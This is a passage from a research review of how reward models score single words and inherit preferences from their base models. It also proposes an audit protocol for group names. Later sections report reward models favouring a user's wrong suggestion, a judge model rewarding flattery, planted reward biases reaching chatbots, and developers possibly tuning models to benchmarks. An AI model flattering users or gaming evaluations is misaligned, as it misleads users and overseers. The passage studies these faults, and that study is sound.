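The lists also aren't controlled for valence, which could provide another explanation of the agency and communion result. Suppose communion words are on average one point more pleasant than agency words. Suppose also that each point of valence raises reward for "the greatest thing ever", and lowers it for "the worst thing ever", by 1.0 in Gemma-based models but only 0.5 in Llama-based ones. Communion words would then score higher than agency words for "the greatest thing ever", by 1.0 in the Gemma-based models and 0.5 in the Llama-based ones, and lower by the same amounts for "the worst thing ever". This would match the reported pattern, including the reversal, even if the families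 differed only in their sensitivity to pleasantness.

Weak sensitivity to valence can't fully explain the model's word preferences. R-Lla-3B scored "freedom" above "love", although "love" tied for the highest valence in Mohammad's 2018 lexicon. Weak sensitivity could shrink the lead of "love" over "freedom" but not reverse it. We don't know how much it explains across the full word lists, because the statistical model in the 2026 study had no term for valence.

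Graded ratings would allow a better test. Mohammad (2025), in *Words of Warmth*, had people rate about 26,000 English words for trust and sociability on a scale from −3 to 3. A word's warmth is whichever of its two scores is further from zero. "Uplifting" scored 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. The split-half reliability of the warmth scores was 0.97. The lexicon's competence scores are the dominance ratings from the 2025 version of the NRC VAD lexicon.

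Psychologists treat warmth and competence as closely related to communion and agency, though they are not identical. Researchers could regress each reward model's scores on warmth, competence, valence and word frequency, then compare the warmth and competence coefficients between the two families. If the difference between families disappeared, valence or frequency would more likely explain it. The difference might instead become clearer, since *Navigating Motivation* cites earlier findings that agency and communion are negatively related once valence is held constant.

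The warmth ratings also have drawbacks. Mohammad left out words with near-neutral valence. Raters also judged many inanimate objects moderately unsociable, so a low warmth score for "table" would have little to do with human relationships.

### How much the base model explains

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed open questions about how base models influence reward models, including whether the base model affects what a reward model learns from preference data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) improved reward model performance by up to 14% by replacing the most common base model with a better one.

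You can't tell which words a reward model favours from its benchmark score. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried to explain why some pairs of reward models rank tokens more similarly than others. They tested four possible reasons: the same base model, the same developer, a similar number of parameters, or nearby places on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each was significantly related to similarity when tested alone. According to the 2026 paper, the base model explains 27% of the variation in similarity, presumably on its own.

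In a regression with all four predictors, leaderboard rank accounted for almost all of the explained variation, and the base model's effect (p < 0.10) fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The best regression used only rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variation. Christian and colleagues concluded that the base model matters beyond what rank explains.

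That evidence is weak, but so is the evidence that rank matters more. The measure of similarity in rank was:

1 / (1 + difference in rank)

Rank similarity is 0.50 for neighbours on the leaderboard and 0.17 for models five places apart. The three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models were in places 2, 3 and 5, and the Llama models were in places 10, 11, 12, 17, 19 and 20. All nine pairs of models within three places of each other share a base-model family, so the regression had little chance of separating the effect of rank from that of base model.

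The regression may also have included each model's perfect correlation with itself. This would have given rank similarity a large and meaningless advantage, because it is the only one of the four measures that reaches 1 solely when a model is compared with itself.

The ten released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show where their word preferences come from. Answering that requires either examining the base models themselves or running an experiment that changes only the base model, and the 2026 study did both.

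### Word probabilities before reward training

If reward models inherit the difference from their base models, the base models should already show it. Christian and colleagues gave the 54 prompts to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, then ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the log probability each model assigned to each noun as an answer.

Again, Llama ranked agency words higher for the positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the differences reversed for the negative prompts. The test for this three-way pattern gave F(1, 208) = 58.3, and F(1, 208) = 43.2 in the pretrained versions.

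The formula F / (F + 208) converts these figures into shares of variation. In the tuned models, the pattern accounts for about 22% of the variation that the other effects leave unexplained, compared with about 17% in the pretrained models. Most of the difference was therefore present before anyone trained the models on example replies or human preferences.

Each data point in this test is one model's median rank for one category and one prompt. The pattern is consistent across prompts, but the test covers only one small model from each family.

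### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

To compare more models, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. Solving the first section's formula for how training changes a chatbot's probabilities gives the reward:

r = (1/β) × ln(p₂ / p₁) + (1/β) × ln(Z)

Here p₁ and p₂ are a reply's probabilities before and after training, r is its reward and β is a constant. Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the last term is too, and only ln(p₂ / p₁) affects the order of the replies. As with ordinary reward scores, the zero point is arbitrary.

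The formula works for any two language models that both give every token a nonzero probability, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, r is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. This is called an implicit reward.

In practice, very unlikely tokens spoil the ranking, as they did in the comparison of Gemma's answers for "best" and "worst". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

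weighted score = ½ × (p₁ + p₂) × ln(p₂ / p₁)

An example with invented probabilities shows the effect:

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 50% | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A fragment of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | almost 0 |

The code would be Llama's most distinctive answer by the log ratio, but it disappears under the weighted score, which puts "Freedom" and "Love" at opposite ends.

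The weighted score measures which differences between the two models would be visible in their answers, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. Swapping the models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else, which is not true of some other weightings.

To check that the weighted score can detect a known change, the researchers made a version of Gemma 2 2B that favoured ten words from the moral dictionary: "respect", "authority", "tradition", "honor", "obedience", "permission", "hierarchy", "leadership", "duty" and "compliance". They paired each word with 36 positive prompts and trained the model on the 360 examples 50 times. On nine prompts left out of training, the model always answered with one of the ten words.

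Christian and colleagues then compared the original and altered models using eight candidate measures. Four of them, including the weighted score, put all ten words in the top ten when the prompt had the same chat formatting as in training. Without that formatting, the weighted score tied with a version that used only the altered model's probability as the weight. They write in the main text that the weighted score beat every other measure, but report this tie in the appendix. They chose the weighted score because it treats the two models symmetrically.

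This was an easy test because, after 50 rounds of training, the ten words were the altered model's usual answers, and any measure that emphasises likely answers should find them. It doesn't show that the score would detect a subtle shift. By design, the score also ignores words that neither model is likely to produce, so it can't reveal a penalty on slurs or swear words.

**Freedom and love.** When the researchers compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens (0.504). "Love" had the second lowest (−0.386), after a formatting mark. They then compared seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, so differences in size can't explain the contrast between the families.

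The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model. The score for "Freedom" in the comparison with Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.504 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.830 for the middle one and 1.294 for the largest. If Llama's probability for "Freedom" were 50%, these scores would imply Gemma probabilities of about 9%, 2% and 0.3%. The gap may have grown because larger Gemma models put more probability on their top answer, and not because they favour words about communion more strongly.

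The rest of the list supports the agency and communion contrast less well. "Information", "Knowledge" and "Discovery" are on Llama's side of the list, but so are "Friend" and "Har" (probably "Harmony"), which fit communion better. On this prompt, the two families clearly differ most on "Freedom" and "Love". It is less clear that their differences on other likely answers fit the same contrast.

A high implicit reward also doesn't guarantee a high score from an actual reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, found that implicit reward models generalise worse than ordinary ones with the same training data and base model, because they rely more on superficial cues. The paper is about models trained on preferences, but its finding is a good reason to test actual reward models as well.

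### Training on the same data

Released reward models could differ because of their preference data. These data often contain replies written by language models, and a reward model might learn to favour those models' style. Fein and colleagues tested for this by checking whether rewards rise when a reply is more likely under one language model than under several others. They note that popular preference datasets contain many replies from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A reward model's Llama-like preferences could therefore come from its base model or its data.

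To separate the two, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings and changing only the base model. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the Bradley-Terry penalty described in the first section. The data came from two collections that don't overlap:

- Skywork v0.2, with about 77,000 preference pairs, which they used in full
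- Unified Feedback, with about 850,000 pairs, from which they took sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000

The researchers trained each model on two passes through its data, in batches of 16 pairs. They saved a copy of the model after every 1,000 batches and used each copy to score the full vocabulary.

In the Skywork runs, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher from the first saved copy, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and then stayed roughly constant. The word ranks had settled about a third of the way through training, before the models had been trained on every pair once, and going through the pairs again did not close the gap.

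Training made the two models' word rankings more similar. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "compromises", "marriages" and "families", and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The shared preference data evidently moved both models towards a common ranking, but they did not fully converge.

The highest-scoring tokens show a less clear pattern. At the end of training, the Llama-based model's top five were "groot", "LOVE", "LIFE", ".SUCCESS" and "imagination", and "freedom" was not among them. The Gemma-based model already scored "sonder" highest after 1,000 batches. R-Gem-2B also gave this rare word a high score, so the preference is more likely to come from the base model than from the preference data.

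### How much data it takes

The choice between the Skywork and Unified Feedback datasets made little difference, but larger datasets narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating this gap takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more.

That estimate depends heavily on the 106,000-pair runs, the only ones above the threshold. Every model went through its data twice, so larger datasets also meant more training. Runs with 106,000 pairs used about 13,000 batches, compared with about 1,600 for 13,000 pairs. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that new pairs matter more than extra training, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

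Two other results show that 100,000 pairs is not a general rule.

The researchers also trained reward models on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. These favoured communion over agency even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. With the Skywork data, the gap did not narrow during training and may have widened. It was still present with 106,000 training pairs.

A gap that holds steady or widens with more preference data suggests that the base model also affects what a reward model learns from that data, since a gap left over only from pretraining should have shrunk. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* raised this possibility in 2023. The measure also calls for caution, because a model's median ranks for two lists of words can give a different impression from its highest-scoring tokens. The Qwen-based model's top five tokens at the end of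 training included "Create", "Learning" and "Creators", which hardly look like a preference for relationships.

Christian and colleagues also plotted a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another team, probably R-Lla-3B and R-Gem-2B. The team had trained both on more than 630,000 pairs, and the gap between them was still large. But the training method was unusual. It kept the part of the base model that generates text and added a penalty to preserve the model's ability to write. This may also have preserved the base model's preferences, so the result doesn't show that the gap would remain after ordinary training on that many pairs.

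### What the training experiment says about cause

The data and settings were the same, so something about the base models must have caused the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap, but probably not why it was in the same direction with both data sources. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) provides some independent support. It tracked how chatbots trade off values during preference training, and according to Christian and colleagues, the differences between base models were again largest at the start, then narrowed but did not disappear.

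The two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, differ in pretraining text, size, design, tokenizer and instruction tuning. The experiment started from instruction-tuned versions, so it alone can't show that the gap comes from pretraining. The evidence for that is the word probabilities in the pretrained versions, but they can't show whether the text or the model's design is responsible. Separating the two would require pretraining the same model on different text, which takes far more compute than training a reward model.

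The training method may also have helped preserve the base models' preferences. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the parameters might eliminate the gap with fewer pairs, or it might make no difference.

All the reward models in the experiment had 2 or 3 billion parameters. The comparisons of word probabilities suggest that the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" grows with model size, but they don't show whether larger reward models would need more preference data to overcome it.

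The experiment also tracked only agency and communion, so it did not test whether the agreement with valence ratings or the penalty on taboo words comes from the base model. Those could have different origins. Raters' choices probably provide plenty of evidence against offensive replies, but few would bear on whether freedom is better than love.

Researchers could test this by calculating each saved copy's correlation with valence, and its average score for taboo words compared with equally pleasant and common words. If the first copy, which had learned from only 16,000 pairs, already had a correlation with valence close to the final value, the base model would be the likely source of that correlation. If the penalty on taboo words were small in the first copy and grew to a similar size in the Llama-based, Gemma-based and Qwen-based models, the penalty would more likely come from the preference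 data.

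## Whether agreement with word ratings can validate or audit a reward model

Researchers could compare reward scores with word ratings to validate a reward model, by checking whether its scores measure human preference, or to audit it for specific faults, such as low scores for the names of some ethnic groups. Agreement with the ratings is weak evidence of validity, because a model can match them without having learned which replies people prefer. The ratings are more useful in an audit, where they help rule out innocent explanations for a low score.

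### What validation would require

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, includes three that would apply to a reward model:

- Convergent validity means that the scores agree with related measures, such as people's choices between the same replies.
- Discriminant validity means that the scores don't depend on things that should not matter, such as capital letters or how common a word is.
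- Criterion validity means that the scores predict an outcome people care about, such as how a chatbot behaves after training.

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025) gave 17 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But the scores did not predict behaviour. If anything, models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised their warmth.

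One explanation Jung and colleagues suggest is that blunt questionnaire items trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Reward scores aren't questionnaire answers, so they may not fail in the same way. But a bare group name given as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" is also blunt and unusual, and could have a similar effect.

### Why a correlation with valence proves little

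A sentiment classifier, which only learns to tell positive text from negative, would agree closely with valence ratings. In *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, Plisiecki (2025) trained language models on existing word ratings, without any data on which replies people prefer. The models' predictions for new English words correlated with human ratings at up to 0.95.

A sentiment classifier would also make a poor reward model, since tone alone has little effect on which reply raters choose. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a reward model that used both the full text and features such as toxicity picked the preferred reply 83% of the time.

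Two measures can each correlate with a third and still be unrelated to each other. If reward correlates with valence at r_rv, and valence correlates with people's preferences at r_vp, the correlation between reward and preferences can be anywhere in this range:

r_rv × r_vp ± √((1 − r_rv²)(1 − r_vp²))

Suppose the correlation between reward and valence (r_rv) is 0.80 and the correlation between valence and preferences (r_vp) is 0.50. The correlation between reward and preferences could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so the strong correlation with valence leaves it almost undetermined.

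A low correlation with valence is not a fault in itself either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several equally good short answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a gap between the two groups larger than the spread among the correct answers. It would be a flaw if the model's scores for "red", "green" and "violet" on this question closely followed how pleasant people find those words.

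People value some unpleasant things, so nobody knows how strongly reward scores should correlate with valence ratings, even for "the greatest thing ever", where valence should matter.

### Baselines

A correlation of 0.60 with valence is hard to interpret without knowing what other models, and people, would get on the same words.

The base model shows how much agreement with human ratings existed before reward training. It has no reward score, but researchers can use the difference between a word's log probabilities for the "best" and "worst" prompts. A sentiment classifier shows how much agreement is possible without data on preferences between replies. A second sample of people shows how much agreement to expect, given that people's ratings also differ from each other.

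That second sample would be most useful if its members did the reward model's task, choosing the better of two one-word answers to a prompt, instead of rating their feelings. Their choices could then replace valence ratings as the standard.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reward model picked the majority's answer in 75% of pairs, a sentiment classifier in 72%, the base model in 70% and a second group of people in 85%. The reward model would be only 3 percentage points above the classifier and 10 below the second group of people, even though 75% sounds respectable on its own.

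People's choices would also help test discriminant validity. Reward scores tend to rise with word frequency, but this may be because common words are better answers. If frequency affected the model's choices more than people's, the excess would be a fault in the model.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with those of a human majority, using full replies rather than single words and isolating features such as length, jargon and vagueness. Model and human preferences conflicted in 39.4% of evaluations overall, and in more than half of those on jargon and vagueness.

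### Predicting what happens after training

RewardBench 2 shows how researchers can test criterion validity. Malik and colleagues had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question in a set of maths, coding, factual and other tasks, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to yield better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

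The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. When Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 of the reward models, the weakest reward models produced worse chatbots, but all the decent ones worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because their base model came from a different model family than the chatbot.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, found weaker correlations. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their results in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their results in reinforcement learning. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14. These figures could all come from comparing just six reward models, in which case a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

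No published study seems to have tested whether agreement with word ratings predicts anything about a trained chatbot. The ten reward models from 2025 are too few for a good test, because a correlation across ten models has to exceed 0.63 to be significant. With 113 models, a correlation of 0.19 would be enough if the models were independent.

### A protocol for auditing group names

An audit needs a narrower question than validation does. For example, does a reward model give the neutral names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups lower scores than other nouns for people that are equally pleasant, exciting, acceptable and common? Auditors could answer it in five steps:

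1. Choose the group names, and match each one with several ordinary nouns for people, such as "teachers" or "neighbours", that have similar valence, arousal, tabooness and frequency.
2. Score all the words under positive, negative and neutral prompts, with several wordings of each.
3. For each kind of prompt, fit a regression that predicts reward from those four measures, using only the ordinary nouns. Use it to predict a score for each group name, and subtract the prediction from the actual score. The result is the name's residual.
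4. Test whether each residual is larger than chance would produce, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Ask people to review the names that remain.

Exact matches are rare, so the regression accounts for the differences that remain after matching. Plisiecki developed a procedure that could help with the matching by searching for pairs of words that have similar meanings and differ only on chosen ratings.

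A neutral prompt should be one for which every word on the list is an equally good answer, such as "Name a group of people, in one word." A low score for "Germans" can be reasonable when the prompt asks for the greatest or the worst thing ever, but not when "Germans" is a correct answer.

Residuals are also unaffected by reward scores' lack of a fixed zero point, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores raises the actual and predicted scores equally. Auditors can therefore compare a name's residuals across prompts.

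Plisiecki used regression to audit a model that rates the sentiment of Polish text. The gender and party of the politicians named in the text explained up to 66% of the variation in predicted valence. This effect came from the personal biases of the people who labelled the training data.

The correction in step four matters because audits involve many tests. Testing 40 names with three kinds of prompt takes 120 tests, and if all the names were harmless, about six tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Christian and colleagues used in 2026 to compare reward model families, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This makes it strict, so it can miss real faults.

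The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged names. Auditors sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position) / m, and flag the names that correspond to it and to every p-value before it.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, auditors test five group names, A to E, with the neutral prompt, and the residuals of the ordinary nouns have a standard deviation of 0.50.

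| Name | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.60 | 1.00 | −1.60 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.30 | −1.20 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.20 | 1.25 | −1.05 | 0.036 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The auditors would flag D, B and E without correction, D and B with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and only D with the Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.01 for every name.

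If the model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, D's residual implies that people would choose an otherwise similar noun over D 83% of the time, and B's residual implies 77% for B.

The positive and negative prompts help explain why the scores are low. If B's residual is also −1.20 for these prompts, the model seems to penalize the name whatever the question. Suppose D's residual is −2.60 for positive prompts and −0.60 for negative ones. Half the sum is −1.60, which matches the neutral prompt and suggests a general penalty on mentioning D. Half the difference is −1.00, which suggests that the model also scores D as something bad.

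Next, reviewers see each flagged name beside its matched nouns and pick the better answer to the neutral prompt. They choose D as often as the other nouns, so D's score still counts as a fault. They choose B only 30% of the time, saying that the word is dated and sounds hostile. The model scores B slightly lower than these choices warrant, but most of B's low score reflects a judgment that people share.

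The p-values in the table assume that residuals follow a bell curve, which may not hold because reward scores are skewed. A safer method is to count how many ordinary nouns have a residual at least as extreme as the name's. With 200 nouns, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 120 tests would require a p-value of about 0.0004, which takes about 2,400 nouns.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' choices, similarly keeps a suspected bias only if the model's scores conflict with human preference and change as expected when researchers edit the replies in both directions. Auditors could apply the same editing test to group names in full replies.

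### Objections to testing single words

People rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers, so we may learn little about ordinary replies from scores for single words. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for longer replies in 2025, but they did not use those replies to formally test their hypotheses about framing or agreement with people. The searches also returned text that no chatbot would normally write, such as a high-scoring answer to the "best thing" question that began "Ultimate answer & undervalued".

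Scores for single words can't reveal some of a reward model's faults. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected replies in RewardBench 2. In the subset that tests whether replies stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest features were not words, and length and formatting dominated the list. A reward model could rely on such shortcuts and still score individual words sensibly, so a word audit can find faults but can't show that a model has none.

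Whether a word is a good answer also depends on context. "Erection" suits a question about puberty and few others, so a low score on one prompt is not a fault by itself. The protocol partly addresses this by comparing words under the same prompt and by including a prompt to which every word is a correct answer. It can't show whether the model would score the word well in a sex education lesson, so auditors need to test full replies for that.

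Word ratings carry the raters' prejudices, so controlling for the ratings can hide the same prejudices in a reward model. Suppose hostility among raters lowers a group name's valence by 2 points, and the regression predicts 0.5 points more reward for each point of valence. The name's predicted score would then be 1.0 lower, and its residual would be zero if the reward model were exactly as prejudiced as the raters. Auditors should repeat the analysis with each name's valence set to the average of its matched nouns. They could also collect ratings from members of the groups, since the raters for most large norms are young adults who do paid tasks online.

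Finally, a developer could train a reward model to pass the audit without fixing its behaviour elsewhere. Something similar may already happen with benchmarks. Malik and colleagues suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version of RewardBench, because scores on the first and second versions agreed less for outside developers' models than for the team's own. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some names and prompts secret, changing them between audits, and always following up with tests on full replies.

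### Whether a reward model's biases reach the chatbot

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest real case of a word preference reaching a chatbot. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score replies with either word higher than other replies to the same task.

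The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks some of this spread came from reusing the chatbot's own replies as training examples. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used such words more than GPT-5.4 did.

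This case shows that a reward can change how often a chatbot uses a word even if it doesn't favour that word every time, and that the change can spread beyond the prompts where the word was rewarded. Scores for one-word replies might not have given any warning, because the reward favoured creatures in metaphors, and "goblin" on its own might have scored no higher than "table".

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested directly whether a social bias transfers. They took preference data in which a model recommended one of two jobs to a person, and changed a growing share of the labels to favour the gender stereotype. As the share grew, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations. Their film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although the training covered only jobs.

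A different kind of reward passed on much less of the bias. Language-model judges scored each reply on separate criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. One criterion measured whether a reply treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward could reflect little of the stereotype. Gaebler and colleagues trained each chatbot on the highest-scoring replies from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot keeps writing new replies, could pass on more or less of the bias.

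*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) did use reinforcement learning, and found that much of a planted bias was lost between the reward model and the finished chatbot. The study trained reward models to favour a particular kind of reply when certain documents were present. For two datasets, the bias measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward models but about 0.08 and 0.12 in the finished chatbots, or 17–23% as much. The percentages are probably only a rough guide, since a gap in reward and a change in behaviour aren't naturally measured in the same unit.

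The penalty for drifting from the original chatbot may explain this loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a small bias stays small. In the training formula from the first section, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(0.1 × β). The penalty that Malik and colleagues used corresponds to a β of 20, so a gap of 0.1 would multiply these odds by about 7.4 if training reached its theoretical end point. Real training probably stops well short of that. Best-of-N sampling has no penalty, so it picks the highest-scoring reply however small its lead.

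There seems to be no direct evidence on whether low single-word scores for group names make a chatbot mention those groups less or describe them less favourably. Christian and colleagues say they don't know how the patterns they found interact with the rest of training. Researchers could test the effect on mentions by training two copies of a chatbot with reward models that differ only in their penalty on group names, then counting how often each copy names the groups when answering ordinary questions about history, religion or neighbourhoods.

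### Biases in newer reward models

Newer reward models are more accurate than those in the 2025 study, but they still have clear biases. Skywork's V2 model based on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 when Malik and colleagues published their results. N-Gem-27B, the best of the ten older models in their table of top scores, scored 76.7%. Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork model, along with three other recent reward models and an older one.

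Favouring answers that agree with the user was among the most serious problems. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four recent models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 58% of cases, and the older model did so in 63%. Across all five models, accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, and it varied with that answer's position in a list.

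Rewards also depended slightly on writing style. The correlation between a reply's reward and how typical the reply was of a particular language model averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished, for example, long answers from short ones, and removed it. This helped with length, expressions of doubt and answer position, but not with agreement with the user. They list fairness among the concepts that probably resist this kind of repair, so the method may not work for group names, which they did not test. They also did not examine whether any of the biases reached a trained chatbot.

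### Judges that write their verdicts

Some developers replace reward models with language models that judge each reply in a written verdict. These judges can also be compared with human word ratings, but scoring a whole vocabulary would be slow and expensive because each verdict takes many tokens.

The simplest approach is to give the judge each word as a reply and ask for a rating on a scale. Many words would get the same rating, which makes small differences hard to detect. Asking the judge to choose between replies avoids this. Malik and colleagues tried both approaches with full replies. They asked judges either to rate one reply or to pick the best of four, and reported whichever worked better for each judge.

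Best-worst scaling suits an audit especially well because the judge can do nearly the same task as human raters. Given a prompt and four words, the judge would pick the best and worst answers. If each of 240 words appeared in eight sets, it would evaluate 480 sets. Researchers could then score the words with the formula Mohammad used for his 2018 ratings and run the rest of the audit as before.

The order of the words in each set could affect the verdict. In the study by Jung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers to a racism questionnaire when the answer options were listed in reverse. Auditors should show each set in several orders and check that the verdicts agree. They should also count refusals, because a judge's refusal to compare group names is missing data and should not be read as a neutral score.

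When a language model's word probabilities are available, the implicit reward that Christian and colleagues used in 2026 is an alternative that requires fewer resources. However, it measures which answers the model would give, and the model may score other replies by a different standard.

Judges that score separate criteria can be checked more directly. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to Gemma's rankings of replies and found a positive weight on flattering the user, even though the written principles Gemma was supposed to apply discourage flattery. They could see this fault in the weights and correct it without testing any words.
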